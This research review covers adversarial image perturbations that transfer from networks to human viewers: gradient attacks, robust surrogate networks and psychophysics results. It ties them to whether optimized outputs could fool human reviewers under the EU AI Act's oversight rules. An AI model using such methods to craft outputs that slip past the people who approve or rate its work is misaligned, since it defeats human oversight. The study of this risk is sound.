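# Adversarial examples against human perception and what they mean for human oversight of AI

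## What adversarial examples are and how human perception is tested

An adversarial example is an input optimized to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier is usually a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures, sounds or text into categories, but it can also be a person. Developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on human reviewers to catch its errors. A reviewer is anyone who judges an AI system's output or decides whether its action may go ahead. Can an optimization process find a wrong output that looks right to the reviewer who must approve it?

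Adversarial examples were first discovered in machines. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name, after experiments in which researchers altered a network's answer at will with changes too small to see. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph that a network labels "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After a change that people can barely see, the same network labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. The change added to the original picture or sound is called the perturbation.

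Many descriptions of adversarial examples include the idea that the change is invisible. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theory paper, introduces an adversarial example as a natural-looking input and stresses that the eye may be unable to tell it from the original. If invisibility were essential, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, since a change that alters what a person sees is visible. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore keep only the mistake as the defining feature. They point out that "mistake" cannot mean disagreement with human judgment, because people could then never be mistaken. People can be wrong about whether a number is prime, for example, because the answer does not depend on what anyone thinks.

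Photographs offer no such independent standard, so Elsayed and colleagues treat the label people gave the unaltered picture as correct and assume that it stays correct after a small perturbation. This assumption matters because a large enough change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a viewer who then answers "dog" is right.

### How gradient descent finds a perturbation

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. In training by gradient descent, software repeatedly computes how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the network's error (this list of sensitivities is the gradient) and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Carlini explains that an attacker uses the same method but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input.

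Take a photograph x of a cat and suppose the attacker wants the answer "dog". Write t for the target class, δ for the perturbation and P(t | x + δ) for the probability that the network gives to "dog" when it receives the altered picture. The attacker's problem is:

maximize log P(t | x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. The search starts from the unaltered picture. The software computes, for every red, green and blue value of every pixel, whether raising that value would push the probability of "dog" up or down. It moves each value one small step in the helpful direction. If a value has now drifted further from its original than the budget permits, the software sets it back to the limit. Then the network processes the new picture and the cycle begins again. With x′ for the current picture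 and α for the step size, one cycle is:

x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(∇ log P(t | x′)))

Elsayed and colleagues used steps of 2 on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. This repeated procedure is called projected gradient descent. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already described a fast method of generating adversarial examples that takes a single step of size ε. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave largely linearly, so many tiny changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large change.

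The cat-to-dog perturbation is targeted because the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. An untargeted perturbation only lowers the probability of the correct class, without aiming for a particular wrong answer. The two types are the same for a reviewer who can only approve or reject, since there is only one wrong answer.

### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers state perturbation budgets in either the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 2 allows every value to change, but by no more than 2 levels out of 255. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole image, so an L2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

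*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which gives 150,528 values, each running from 0 to 1. The greatest possible L2 distance between two such images is about 388. Two photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of up to about 30 do not impair people's recognition of objects. In an image of this format, changing every value by 2 levels gives an L2 size of about 3, and changing them all by 32 levels gives about 49.

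Neither norm measures what a person notices. Elsayed and colleagues observed that a small change can look larger in a dark region of a picture, and the eye sees less fine detail away from the centre of gaze. Two perturbations of equal norm may therefore affect a viewer very differently.

### Transfer, surrogates and adversarial training

The procedure above requires access to the inner workings of the network under attack. An attacker without that access can still exploit transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example designed on one system also works on another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that networks with different numbers of layers or different training pictures often fail on the same adversarial examples. So the attacker designs the perturbation on a surrogate network they can access and then tries it on the target.

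Several surrogates work better than one. Elsayed and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of ten networks and ran the search on that average, which favours perturbations that do not depend on the quirks of any single network. On two networks not used to design the perturbations, the attack succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the pictures and the condition.

The main defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems, where θ stands for the parameters, y for the correct label and L for the network's error:

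minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part attacks the current network on each training picture, and the outer part adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies the attacked pictures correctly. This produces a robust network, whereas an ordinary network is trained only on unaltered data. Robust networks still make mistakes under attack. The best network of Mądry and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, classified 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, and 64% under transfer attacks. Later work did better, but Carlini says progress on this benchmark levelled off in the four years after 2020, despite some nine thousand papers on the subject. Experiments on people use robust networks for a different purpose, as surrogates.

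### Why nobody can run the attack on a brain directly

Gradient descent requires a function that software can differentiate, so the attacker must know how each part of the system responds to the others. Nobody has such a description of a human visual system. Its connections and their strengths cannot be read off, many connections run backwards from later stages to earlier ones, and the eyes keep moving over the scene. Because a direct attack on a person is impossible, Gaziv and colleagues compare people with surrogate networks that, like the people, were not used to design the images.

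Transfer is one way around this obstacle, but it works only to the extent that the surrogate and the person respond to the same features. Researchers can make transfer more likely by making the surrogate more like an eye. Elsayed and colleagues put a layer in front of each network that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the retina does. Researchers can also build a surrogate from biological measurements. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who fitted a network to the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to alter pictures. Monkeys and people both reacted as the network predicted, though the alterations were far from subtle.

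The other way is trial and error, which means showing people many versions, recording their answers, and varying the ones that work. Doing this one value at a time is hopeless. Estimating a single gradient by altering each of the image's 150,528 values would take more than 150,000 answers, or over five days without a break at three seconds each, and changing one value would almost never alter an answer anyway. Searches that vary whole pictures or texts need fewer answers. The important factor is optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the search selects for outputs that score well with the judge. This pressure can be high without any attacker, as when a company trains an AI system using human ratings as the reward.

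### How experimenters test people

People who have time to look rarely mistake a lightly perturbed image of a cat for a dog, so asking them to name the animal would usually reveal no effect. Detecting weaker effects takes methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception under controlled conditions.

One way to test human perception is to show pictures briefly. In the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, each picture stayed on the screen for about 63 milliseconds. It was followed by a mask, a series of ten high-contrast random patterns shown for 20 milliseconds each, which cuts short the brain's processing of the picture. People then make errors even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect that raises or lowers accuracy shows up in the error rate. The short exposure also leaves the brain less time to use its feedback connections, so its processing more closely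 resembles a single pass through a network. However, the test is less realistic, because a radiologist or a content moderator can usually look for longer.

In a forced-choice task, the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers, even when none seems right. Random guessing gives the chance level, which is 50% with two options and about 11% with the nine that Gaziv and colleagues offered. An average reliably above chance means that something in the picture influenced the choice. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, demonstrated the method on a live audience. He showed two nearly identical pictures, neither of a cat, and asked which looked more like one. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the picture perturbed toward "cat" than for the other. People can copy their neighbours in a show of hands, which a proper experiment prevents.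 This result could occur without anyone seeing a cat, and a shift in forced choices is much weaker evidence than a person spontaneously reporting the wrong object.

How often people agree with a network's label for an adversarial image depends heavily on the other labels they can choose from. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by Zhou and Firestone, found that people could often pick out the label a network had given to pictures that look like nonsense. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* In a version with 48 labels, close to 90% of participants had agreed with the network at above-chance rates, but on average they agreed on only about 10% of the pictures, where guessing would give 2%. Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with ten of the pictures and four options each. Participants chose the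 network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong options were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the wrong options shared obvious features with the picture, against a chance level of 25%. For example, it is easy to choose "volcano" for a fluorescent orange curve when the alternatives look nothing like it, but much harder when they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

Control images address another possible explanation, that the perturbation may simply degrade the picture. Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the two test networks' answers on no more than about 1.5% of images. If people make more errors with the upright version, general damage to the picture is a poor explanation, though it isn't fully ruled out.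 Veerabadran and colleagues note that a large upright perturbation might happen to cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one leaves them clear.

Another control removes the correct answer from the choices. The experimenter shows a picture of an airplane, perturbed toward "dog", to someone who may answer only "cat" or "dog". Both answers are wrong, so a loss of accuracy cannot explain a tendency to choose "dog". Veerabadran and colleagues also dropped the time limit and let participants compare two perturbed versions of the same picture.

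Participants may also not be paying attention. Gaziv and colleagues recruited people online and mixed ten pictures of a blue circle or triangle into each session of 130 trials. Anyone who got these wrong was presumably clicking at random, so the researchers used each person's error rate on these pictures to correct their other answers.

### What human oversight consists of

People oversee AI in several ways. Raters compare a system's answers during training, and their preferences shape its later behaviour. Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, approve or refuse actions such as deleting files or sending payments. Moderators decide whether posts that software has flagged should stay up, and radiologists read scans on which a program has marked suspicious areas. These tasks differ from a laboratory test in almost every detail, but each ends with a judgment by a reviewer who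 may have a blind spot, a class of inputs on which they err systematically rather than at random.

European law requires such judgments. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while these are in use. This does not cover the raters, who work during training. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions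 in policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* press release describes the two groups as stand-alone systems and systems embedded in products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some products where sector law already protects people equally well.

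Even once it applies, the article deals with only part of the problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A reviewer who is fully alert to automation bias may also misjudge an output that a search process has fitted to human perception, because the error is in what the reviewer sees, not in how much they trust the machine. The two-person rule helps to the extent that the two people err on different cases. If each independently misses one false match in ten, both will miss one in a hundred, but if they miss the same ones, the second person adds nothing. An adversarial example that works on people in general would cause reviewers to miss the same cases.

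## Image changes made with ordinary networks that bias human viewers

Two reviewers will both misjudge an adversarial image only if the perturbation exploits something their vision has in common. Elsayed and colleagues ran the first thorough test of whether perturbations computed on ordinary networks exploit anything in human vision. They found a modest effect on people who saw each picture for a fraction of a second. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the first, found a weaker effect from much smaller perturbations on people who could look for as long as they liked. The same kinds of picture affect networks far more strongly.

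### Large perturbations seen briefly

The 2018 experiment used three pairs of familiar objects: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each session used one pair, and the 38 participants pressed one of two buttons to report what they had seen. Each participant completed between 140 and 950 trials. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, before the masks replaced it.

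Participants sat 61 cm from the screen in a dim room. Each of the ten networks had a simulated retina in front of it that blurred the outer parts of the picture. The researchers had matched this retina to the viewer's position and the screen size, so they kept the viewing distance fixed.

Elsayed and colleagues limited the perturbation to ε = 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, an eighth of the full brightness range. A change of that size is plainly visible, but a viewer with enough time can still recognise a cat as a cat. The researchers first compressed the photographs into the range from 40 to 215 to leave room for the change. They kept only the adversarial images that fooled all ten networks, and they excluded pictures with obvious colour cues, such as those with large green lawns, which nearly always showed dogs.

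Most participants did worse on the adversarial images than on the unaltered photographs (29 of 35 for pets, 19 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 for vegetables). Most also did worse on them than on the control images with the upside-down perturbation (22 of 35 for pets, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables). The average difference from the control over all trials was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

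Veerabadran and colleagues later quantified this effect as an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial images than with the flipped control (95% confidence interval). The attack had succeeded more than half the time on the two test networks.

Even with the flipped control, every failure to recognize the spider counts as a "snake" answer because participants have only two buttons. The "false" condition avoids this problem by showing an image for which neither button is right. With a slightly larger perturbation limit of ε = 40, participants chose the targeted answer more than half the time in all three pairs, most often for spiders and snakes and least often for vegetables. This is the best evidence in the 2018 experiment that the perturbations add features of the target class rather than just hiding the original object.

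The response times are harder to interpret. In the false condition, the bias was significant only when people answered quickly, and Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly when they were confident. When a correct answer was available, people tended to respond more slowly to adversarial images than to the others, perhaps because the adversarial images contained competing features of two animals. Only two of those comparisons reached significance, and both explanations are post hoc.

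Elsayed and colleagues reported that their images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time, but they had little formal evidence. For one spider that many participants took for a snake, they followed up with an email survey of 13 people. Veerabadran and colleagues tested the cat and dog images on 50 people recruited online. Without a time limit, participants recognized most of the animals, but they got 13.5% of the adversarial images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the flipped ones. The researchers took the remaining difference as a sign that large perturbations may partly work by covering up the animal, though that would not explain the result of the false condition.

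Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper is the 2018 experiment, not a replication of it. According to the paper's data statement, it "was originally presented in" the 2018 work. It has 38 participants, the same three pairs of categories and the same number of people in each. The two papers therefore provide one set of results from brief exposures, analysed twice.

### Small perturbations seen without a time limit

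Veerabadran and colleagues' new evidence starts with Experiment 2. They showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The images stayed on the screen until the participant chose. Because both versions show the same object, the object can't determine the answer, which makes the test sensitive enough for perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

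The perturbations came from six networks. Participants used their own computers and could sit at any distance from the screen. The software therefore randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled the picture at every step of the search, so that the resulting perturbations did not depend on one exact view.

| Experiment | Participants | The two pictures (example) | Targeted choices above 50% (95% interval) |
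|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat, altered to look more cat-like to networks, and the same cat altered to look less so | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | 396 | Another object, perturbed toward "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Another object, perturbed toward "cat", and the same picture perturbed toward "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

The intervals average over the four budgets. The bias grew with the budget. Some target classes worked better than others, but every class was above chance in every experiment.

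Each design makes up for a weakness in another. In Experiment 2, the perturbation might simply have sharpened one cat and blurred the other. Experiment 3 rules out that explanation by adding the same perturbation to both pictures but mirroring it in one. The unmirrored version might still stand out more. In a separate test, people did see it as more distorted, but the researchers found that distortion did not drive participants' choices.

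Experiment 4 goes furthest in ruling out the possibility that participants were simply responding to image quality. Participants saw the same kind of pair in alternating blocks, choosing the more cat-like picture in one block and the more truck-like picture in the next. Someone who always picks the sharper picture, or the uglier one, gives the same answer to both questions and scores 50%. The drawback is that the questions make little sense for some images, such as when participants must decide which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, and participants may have interpreted the task in different ways.

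At ε = 2, participants in Experiment 4 chose the targeted picture 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If a viewer either picks up the perturbation or guesses, the participants' rate corresponds to picking it up in 4 trials out of 100, and the network's to about 71. A very slight influence on every trial could also produce the participants' 52%, and the experiment does not show which happened.

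The experiment could detect such a small departure from chance only because it was large. Each participant answered 96 scored trials, so Experiment 4 collected about 37,000 choices across the four budgets. Inattention also pulls the human figure toward 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor. They included eight trials with an obvious answer and excluded anyone who failed too many of them.

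Participants were not aware of seeing cats in the omelette images, and Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in their summary of the work, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary. When participants classified single adversarial images, they made few errors even at ε = 16. A moderator who looks at one flagged picture would therefore nearly always name its contents correctly. The bias matters more when a judgment is close to a tie, as when a rater compares two almost identical outputs of an AI system.

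Veerabadran and colleagues found that some pictures biased separate groups of participants in the same direction. In almost all conditions of Experiment 4, the strength of the bias varied smoothly from picture to picture, so the average effect did not come from a few unusual images. However, networks are poor at predicting which pictures will bias people most. The picture-by-picture correlation between the bias of a held-out network and the bias of people was 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. An attacker who wanted the most effective image for human viewers would still have to test candidates on people.

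### Convolutional and self-attention networks

Most of the networks in this research are convolutional. They slide small filters across the picture and combine the results over larger and larger areas, a design inspired by early research on the visual cortex. Self-attention networks, which come from language processing, cut the picture into patches and let every patch influence every other. No part of the visual system is known to do this in that form. If transfer to humans depended on a network being built like the brain, image changes made with convolutional networks should bias people more than those made with self-attention networks.

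Veerabadran and colleagues built a convolutional surrogate and a self-attention surrogate from the same training data, with almost equal accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%). In a repeat of Experiment 4, participants chose the targeted picture 51.5% of the time with the convolutional surrogate and 52.5% of the time with the self-attention surrogate. Both rates were above chance, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.062).

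In Experiment 5, 396 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed by each surrogate toward the same class at ε = 16, and chose the one that looked more like the target. They preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points. Its perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, and people were somewhat more likely to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16). When shape and texture conflicted, the self-attention surrogate also relied on shape slightly more often, in 46.9% of cases against 41.7% for the other surrogate. Since people rely heavily on shape, the researchers suspect that such networks represent images in a more human way.

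The experiment does not settle this because, unlike Experiment 4, it has no opposite question to detect participants who favour whichever picture has more visible structure. The researchers checked that brightness and contrast did not differ, but participants could still have chosen pictures for their stronger edges, even if those pictures looked no more like a cat. In the comparison that included the opposite question, the advantage of self-attention was at most one percentage point and of uncertain significance.

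### Can people guess a network's label?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone used adversarial images that other researchers had already published and had not designed with human vision in mind. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as a bagel or a pinwheel. Others were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

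When participants chose between the network's label and a random label from the same collection, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. A crude resemblance could produce this result, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so Zhou and Firestone replaced the random label with the network's second choice. Agreement fell to about 62%, by the calculation of Dujmović and colleagues, but remained above chance. In the 48-label version, it made no difference whether participants were guessing a machine's answer or answering "What is this?"

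Dujmović and colleagues objected to the way Zhou and Firestone had counted agreement in most of their experiments. Zhou and Firestone had reported how many participants scored above chance, and with 48 labels, two matches in 48 pictures were enough to qualify. Even 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network by that measure. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half of the pictures. A few images also accounted for much of the agreement. A pattern labelled "chain-link fence" looked like a chain-link fence, while agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

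They followed the reanalysis with experiments of their own. To test whether the choice of images mattered, they had 100 people pick the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each of ten categories. New participants then agreed with the network's labels well above chance on the convincing images and below chance on the unconvincing ones, although the network had classified both sets with equal confidence. Another experiment used images resembling television static, which the researchers generated by gradient descent from random pixels. Participants had to pick which of three images matched a category, and they performed at chance overall, with no single image identified reliably more often than that.

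Because those images may have exploited the peculiarities of one network, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. People again chose that label often when the alternatives were random, but they chose it less often than chance would predict when the alternatives shared visible features with the picture. An image that fools many networks therefore does not necessarily affect people.

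Firestone reviewed a draft of this paper by Dujmović and colleagues under his own name, and the journal published the reviewers' comments, including his detailed reply, alongside the article. He wrote that the original aim was to refute a claim that fooling images are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and that any agreement above chance, even if low, does refute it. He compared the claim to saying that a diet is totally ineffective, which is false if 95% of dieters lose some weight, however little each of them loses. He also pointed out that he and Zhou had themselves proposed that participants make educated guesses from superficial features. He accepted only the result of the experiment with television static as a real challenge, and he would explain it by the limited sharpness of human eyesight.

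Dujmović and colleagues doubt that explanation. The same algorithm produced some images that people can decipher and others that they cannot, and networks also fail on changes everyone can see, such as altered colours or unusual poses. The two sides largely agree on the facts, though. People do better than chance on many of these images, but they seldom pick the network's label when another label fits the picture just as well.

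### Which of these objections apply to transfer

The objection about counting does not apply to the results of Veerabadran and colleagues, because they report the average share of choices, the measure Dujmović and colleagues prefer. That average was 52%, which already shows that the effect is small.

The objection about selecting images applies only in part. Elsayed and colleagues chose adversarial images that fooled networks, without selecting for how the images looked to people, and the bias in the 2023 work did not come from just a few images. But both teams used a short list of everyday categories and found real differences between those categories, so the effect may differ in size for other subjects, such as tumours on a scan.

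The objection about answer options is the most serious. Both teams balanced their designs to cancel out any resemblance between the original photograph and one of the answers. An airplane may look slightly more like a dog than a cat, but the researchers perturbed such pictures toward "cat" as often as toward "dog". This balancing does not control for a loose resemblance between the perturbation and the answer. The pairs in Experiment 4 were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock, each an animal against a manufactured object. A perturbation that added only a vaguely furry texture would make a picture more cat-like than truck-like, but it would also make it more dog-like.

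The 2018 experiment did set cats against dogs and spiders against snakes, but with budgets 16 to 20 times as large as the smallest one in 2023. Experiment 4 therefore shows that a perturbation of 2 levels can push people in the intended direction, but not how specific the push is. Dujmović and colleagues interpret the 2018 result similarly. They accept that the effect is real, stress that accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points, and attribute the effect to superficial features that people can use when they have to choose.

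### Why the same changes affect people and networks

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to shared image statistics. Photographs of cats have many regularities beyond the outline of a cat, such as which edges, textures and contrasts occur together. A network learns these in training because they help it classify images, and people presumably learn them from a lifetime of seeing. A perturbation toward "cat" adds a trace of these regularities to another picture, which is enough to change a network's answer, but people nearly always still recognize the original object.

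The main support for this explanation is that both types of network produced the bias. Self-attention networks have little in common with the anatomy of the visual cortex, so similar construction cannot be the main cause. The two types do share their training data. This is an argument by elimination, because the researchers did not add or remove particular statistics to test whether the bias depended on them. Elsayed and colleagues had noticed that the perturbations in their own images broke up some edges, strengthened others, changed textures and made use of dark areas, but they had not tested whether any of these caused the bias either.

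In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the simulated retina was important for transfer to humans, after comparing versions of a single cat picture that already looked rather like a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested far more participants and could not detect a reliable benefit from simulating the retina, so an attacker may not need a model of the eye.

Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences between people and networks that may explain why people are much harder to fool. Other studies have linked these differences to robustness in networks. People learn from a richer world than a set of photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming things, represent scenes as separate objects in three dimensions, and have many feedback connections in their brains. The networks in these experiments pass information in only one direction. Feedback could let the brain check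 a first impression of fur against the outline of a vase.

A short exposure limits feedback processing in the brain. Elsayed and colleagues suggested two explanations for why people who can look for longer resist the perturbations. Feedback may make them fundamentally more robust, or they may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that one-directional networks cannot find. The difference is crucial for oversight because, under the first explanation, giving reviewers more time should protect them. Weak transfer from networks to people would then be evidence of human robustness. Under the second, it would show only the limits of the surrogate networks.

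The weak effects of ordinary networks offer only limited reassurance, because robust surrogates produce larger ones. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the work by Gaziv and colleagues, reports that human categories stay "highly stable" under small perturbations from ordinary networks but not under those from robust networks. The stability under ordinary networks need not contradict the 2023 results, because the tests differ in sensitivity. A two-point shift between nearly identical pictures can occur without changing what people call either picture.

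### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent studies cover related questions but do not repeat the 2018 or 2023 experiments. So the evidence that image changes made with ordinary networks can bias people in these tasks still comes from one group of collaborators, though from more than a thousand participants.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used existing brain-imaging recordings from human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Most of its perturbations were too small for people to notice, according to a pilot test. It reports that the perturbations revealed brain-like directions of response in models built on robust networks but not in those built on ordinary ones. This fits the weak transfer from ordinary networks, but the study concerns models of brain activity, not what people see.

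In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how far the agreement between people and networks extends, using robust networks, the type most likely to agree with people. They generated new pictures rather than perturbing photographs, searching the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two networks would confidently put in different categories, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They made 1,008 such pictures using pairs drawn from four networks. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and each picture received ten judgments.

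Each network matched people's choices on 48.6 to 51.3% of the pictures designed to target it. The average had to be 50%, because a choice that matched one network of a pair went against the other. The individual scores could have differed, but none of the four networks did better than the rest. In a simulation, a network that categorized as people do would have scored about 86%. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85 to 87% of the time, so the pictures were not just ambiguous.

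Agreement rose to between 65 and 72% on pictures made to target other networks. Searching against one network evidently finds quirks that people and other networks don't share. Both transfer experiments had reduced this problem by averaging over several networks.

Reznik and colleagues add that each human observer may have hidden quirks of their own. A second reviewer would be a good defence against errors caused by these quirks.

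### Could a photograph make a politician look trustworthy?

Elsayed and colleagues ended their paper by worrying about elections, where someone might alter a politician's photograph so that viewers find the face unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy without knowing why. Veerabadran and colleagues returned to the idea five years later. Their results suggest that a perturbation could make a politician look slightly more like a cat, but they left open whether one could change an impression such as trustworthiness, which they did not test.

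The idea is plausible because psychologists have shifted judgments of trustworthiness by subtly changing the contrast of different parts of a face. But they used ordinary retouching guided by knowledge of how people read faces, which is little evidence that a perturbation from an object classifier would do the same. An attacker would need a surrogate model trained on people's ratings of faces. A test would need pairs of altered portraits, like the pairs in Experiment 4, with viewers choosing the more trustworthy face in one block and the less trustworthy face in another.

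Veerabadran and colleagues argue that a weak influence on each person could still matter across a population, because software can produce such images automatically and in bulk. The 52% figure is a poor guide to how much it would matter. Participants in that experiment had no other basis for choosing, since both pictures showed the same object and neither looked like the target. A voter who sees a portrait usually knows the politician's party and has heard other people's opinions, any of which could outweigh a faint cue in the image. The figure would be more relevant to quick choices between strangers' faces, where appearance is most of the available information.

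## Stronger effects from adversarially trained networks

Perturbations designed on robust networks can change what most people say a picture shows. In a 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, participants saw altered photographs of animals for a fifth of a second. When a perturbation was aimed at a particular wrong animal, participants named that animal 60% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Robust networks are therefore much better surrogates for human vision than ordinary networks, although they still classify many pictures differently from people.

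### Why a robust network is a better surrogate

An ordinary network can use any pattern in its training pictures that helps predict the label, including faint, fine-grained textures that people do not rely on to recognize objects. An attack on such a network searches for the change to a picture that most affects the network's output, within a limit on the size of the change. The resulting change consists largely of these textures and looks like slight noise to a person.

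Adversarial training makes these patterns unreliable, because the attack used in training can reverse them with a small perturbation. The network has to depend on features that are harder to reverse, such as the outline of a head. To change a robust network's answer, a perturbation must alter those features, many of which people also use.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain the problem with ordinary networks using a simple model. It predicts the response of a neuron in the visual cortex as a weighted sum w · x, where x is a list of image features and w holds their weights. Photographs vary a great deal in coarse structure but very little in their finest detail, so fitting the model to them hardly constrains the weights on fine detail. Those weights can be badly wrong without making the predictions much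 worse. But steering the neuron requires changing the image in the direction of w, and then the wrong weights matter a lot.

Suppose a neuron responds only to one coarse feature, with a weight of 1. Across photographs, this feature has a standard deviation of 10, while an unrelated fine feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. A fitted model gives the coarse feature the correct weight of 1 but gives the fine feature a weight of 5 instead of 0. Its predictions still correlate with the neuron's responses at more than 0.99. But a step of length 1 in the direction (1, 5) raises the predicted response by √26, or about 5.1, and the actual response by only 1/√26, or about 0.2. A step of the same length chosen using a model without the error would raise the actual response by 1.

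Adversarial training discourages such errors. In a model of this form, the worst perturbation of size ε increases the absolute error by ε‖w‖:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |y − w · (x + δ)| = |y − w · x| + ε‖w‖

The wrong weight raises ‖w‖ from 1 to 5.1 without improving the predictions, so training pushes it toward zero. Deep networks are not linear, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that it explains the results in people.

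Gaziv and colleagues also had empirical reasons to expect better transfer. Attacks on robust networks often look meaningful to people, and the internal activity of these networks on ordinary photographs resembles that of the primate visual system more closely than the activity of standard networks does. Earlier work had also found that single units deep in robust networks are about as sensitive to small perturbations as neurons at the corresponding stage in monkeys. Gaziv and colleagues reasoned that if this finding was right, people should have large undetected weaknesses.

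### Nine categories and a fifth of a second

The experiment used four versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. One was ordinary, and the other three were adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers used each version to design untargeted perturbations and perturbations targeting each of the eight wrong categories.

The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds with no mask, followed by a blank screen for another 200 milliseconds. They then chose among nine buttons labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The buttons changed places on every trial, and participants had no deadline for answering.

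With untargeted perturbations at an L2 budget of 30 from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers did not name the original category. This does not show that people saw another animal, because someone who recognized nothing and pressed a button at random would also miss the original category eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time.

The targeted result is better evidence because damage to the picture cannot explain why answers converge on a category the researchers picked in advance. Participants chose the intended animal 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing. A participant who still recognized the original animal would almost never choose the intended one.

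The ordinary network's perturbations had no targeted effect. Neither did blending each photograph with a random photograph of the target category until the change reached the same budget. Adversarial training at a larger budget did not always make perturbations more efficient. With the network trained at a budget of 3, an L2 budget of only 9 was enough for more than 10% of answers to be the target category, while the network trained at 10 needed 11. The network trained at a budget of 1 was even less efficient than blending.

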